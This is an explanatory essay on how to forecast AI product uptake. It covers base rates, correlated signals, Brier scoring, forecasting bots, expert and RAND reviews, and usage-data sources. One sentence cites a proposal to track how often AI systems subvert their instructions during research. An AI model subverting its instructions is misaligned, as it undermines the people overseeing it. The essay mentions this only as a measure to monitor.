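Starting at 2% instead of 5% halves the final forecast, a bigger change than ignoring the benchmark. The starting figure usually depends on which past launches the forecaster considers comparable. By Laplace's rule, one success in 38 launches gives 5%, and one in eight gives 20%. A forecaster who counts every chatbot and image generator since 2014 will therefore start lower than one who counts only free products from leading laboratories. Both choices are defensible, so it is more honest to calculate the forecast from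 each and publish the range.

### Signals that share a cause

Several of the encouraging signals in 2022 came from a single model, PaLM: the compute record, the fall in the Metaculus date and, through Minerva and Flan-PaLM, the records on MATH and MMLU. Suppose a forecaster starting at 5% had assigned a likelihood ratio of 2 to each of compute, benchmarks and the Metaculus date. Treating the three as independent would multiply the odds by 8 and raise the forecast to about 30%, while treating them as one piece of evidence would multiply the odds by 2 and raise it to about 10%.

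If the same event moved two signals, the second adds little, so it helps to check what moved each one. Funding and usage overlap, for example, because the October 2022 funding rounds followed the success of image generators that summer.

Forecasters' opinions overlap with every other signal, because forecasters read the same news. Their errors also differ by subject. In an analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Raising every AI forecast by the same factor would therefore have made several of them worse.

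### Write it down and score it

The written record should include the starting figure, each ratio, each discount and the date, because the final percentage alone doesn't show which step went wrong. Forecasts can then be compared by Brier score, where lower is better. If the product reaches 100 million weekly users, a forecast of 31% scores 0.48 and the original 5% scores 0.90. If it does not, they score 0.10 and 0.0025. One result proves little, but scoring the forecast with and without the benchmark signal over thirty or forty questions would show whether benchmarks should get any weight.

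AI systems have made it cheaper to collect that many forecasts. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports a Metaculus contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. A forecaster who uses opinion as a signal should therefore choose a few sources by their record rather than average everyone available.

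Forecasting bots have a proven record on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that it is still unclear how well they handle conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. A bot's answer to a conditional question, such as "If a company makes this product free, will 100 million people use it?", therefore deserves less weight than its answer to an ordinary one.

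### What other forecasters advise

Two years before ChatGPT, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then rate the ideas in it. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 answered and 12 rated the list. The question of which indicators are most useful, with compute, talent, investment, economic impact and benchmarks as examples, scored 4.1 out of 5 for importance. The question of how to check forecasts against results scored highest, at 4.62.

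The item most relevant to the surge was about which new applications and services AI would make possible. It scored 3.41 for importance, below the average of 3.83, and 2.49 for feasibility, one of the lowest scores on the list. With only nine ratings, the exact scores mean little, but they fit the later pattern of forecasters studying AI's capability rather than its uptake.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also warned, rightly in hindsight, that extrapolating a trend is easy and that the hard part is finding an indicator that has enough data and measures something decision makers care about. Their example was a language model's loss, which had no known link to performance on future tasks.

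The RAND Corporation's April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, gives "high" robustness to compute trends, capital investment and the general shift toward earlier dates for advanced AI. It rates the continuation of scaling laws "medium", and specific dates and economic forecasts "low". According to a note, the ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurate it is. Compute is as consistent as a signal can be, which is why its likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who had used these ratings as weights in November 2022 would have relied most on compute, which was always present as a signal, and on investment, which was falling.

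RAND's review concerns the arrival of artificial general intelligence, not the popularity of a product, so the surge isn't a fair test of its conclusions. Its claim that the signals are independent is weaker. It argues that the shift toward earlier dates is a strong signal because surveys, prediction markets and compute models all show it, but it also warns that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. By the PaLM test, much of the agreement among these sources is one piece of news counted several times.

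Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster who placed third in AI Digest's survey, would put the weight elsewhere. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, she called benchmarks the easiest evidence to test and the least informative. She wants to know whether AI makes people produce more, which she described as "a very late but also very clear signal". Her list for AI companies includes:

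- their best internal benchmark scores every three months, whether or not they release a model;
- the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed;
- the results of any randomized trials of their own tools;
- their most worrying safety incidents.

Cotra is looking for a runaway acceleration of AI research, so most of these measures would have shown nothing about a free chatbot. The preference for measuring real-world effects over test scores still applies, but those effects are hard to measure. In a 2025 randomized trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. A later METR trial suggested the opposite, but Mogensen and Stockton caution in *Beyond benchmarks* that problems with the trial's method limit confidence in the result.

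The three also differ on methods. The experts of 2020 rated the importance of forecasting tournaments at 2.99, well below the average for methods, and preferred combining statistics with judgment (4.52). RAND wants frequent tournaments on questions six to 24 months ahead, and Cotra thinks recorded predictions like those of the LEAP panel may be the most flexible tool. The evidence since 2020 favors using tournaments to find out who is right, but not to get good estimates of users or revenue.

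Cotra wants companies to publish their internal measures, because a small government office could not interpret them quickly or persuade the public. RAND's review proposes standard formats in which companies could share such measures securely with regulators and trusted evaluators. Companies are more likely to agree to that, but outside forecasters would not see the measures.

The other dispute is about thresholds. RAND's summary recommends concrete triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research, but a later chapter questions whether "trip wires" work, because AI has passed many milestones without much change in policy. In a forecast, a threshold set in advance is useful even if nobody acts on it, because it prevents the forecaster from changing it afterwards.

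### What a forecaster can get today

Usage data have improved most since 2022. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) samples conversations with its Claude models often enough to show hourly patterns, though it says chat transcripts no longer capture everything people do with AI. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) combines Anthropic's data with figures from Microsoft and OpenAI to compare countries. It found that more people use AI in countries where work is more exposed to it. An increase of 0.10 in the exposure score went with about 203 more users per 1,000 working-age people. Exposure scores therefore help predict where a product will spread, but not when.

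Measures of AI's role in AI research are newer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed tracking how researchers spend their time, what share of research spending goes to computing rather than people, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. Some of what Cotra asked for is now public. Claude's judgment about the next step in a research session matched a human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic put the share of code written by Claude at over 90% by September. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set a level at which its figures would trigger limits, and it describes many such measures as lagging.

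| Signal | Who provides it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of a product | OpenAI and other makers | Irregular, and each company defines a user |
| Website visits | Similarweb | Estimates, and they leave out apps |
| Use by country | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Covers products that already exist |
| Use at work | Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly survey; the US Census Bureau | Slow to include new products |
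| Compute and training costs | Epoch AI | Estimates from partial disclosure |
| Head-to-head preference votes | Chatbot Arena | Compares models, not demand |
| Funding | CB Insights, PitchBook | Later revisions, broad definitions |
| Expert forecasts | LEAP, Metaculus | Often too low on AI progress |
| AI's share of AI research | Anthropic, OpenAI | Companies choose what to publish |
| Code both written and reviewed by AI | No regular public series | Commercially sensitive |

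These sources still have the gap that mattered in 2022, because they cover products that people already use. A new kind of product will have no data series until its maker publishes one or outsiders begin to measure it. Web traffic is probably the best early substitute, since Similarweb can estimate visits to a new site within weeks. A feature inside an existing app may have no outside measure, in which case the forecaster will have to wait for the company's announcement.
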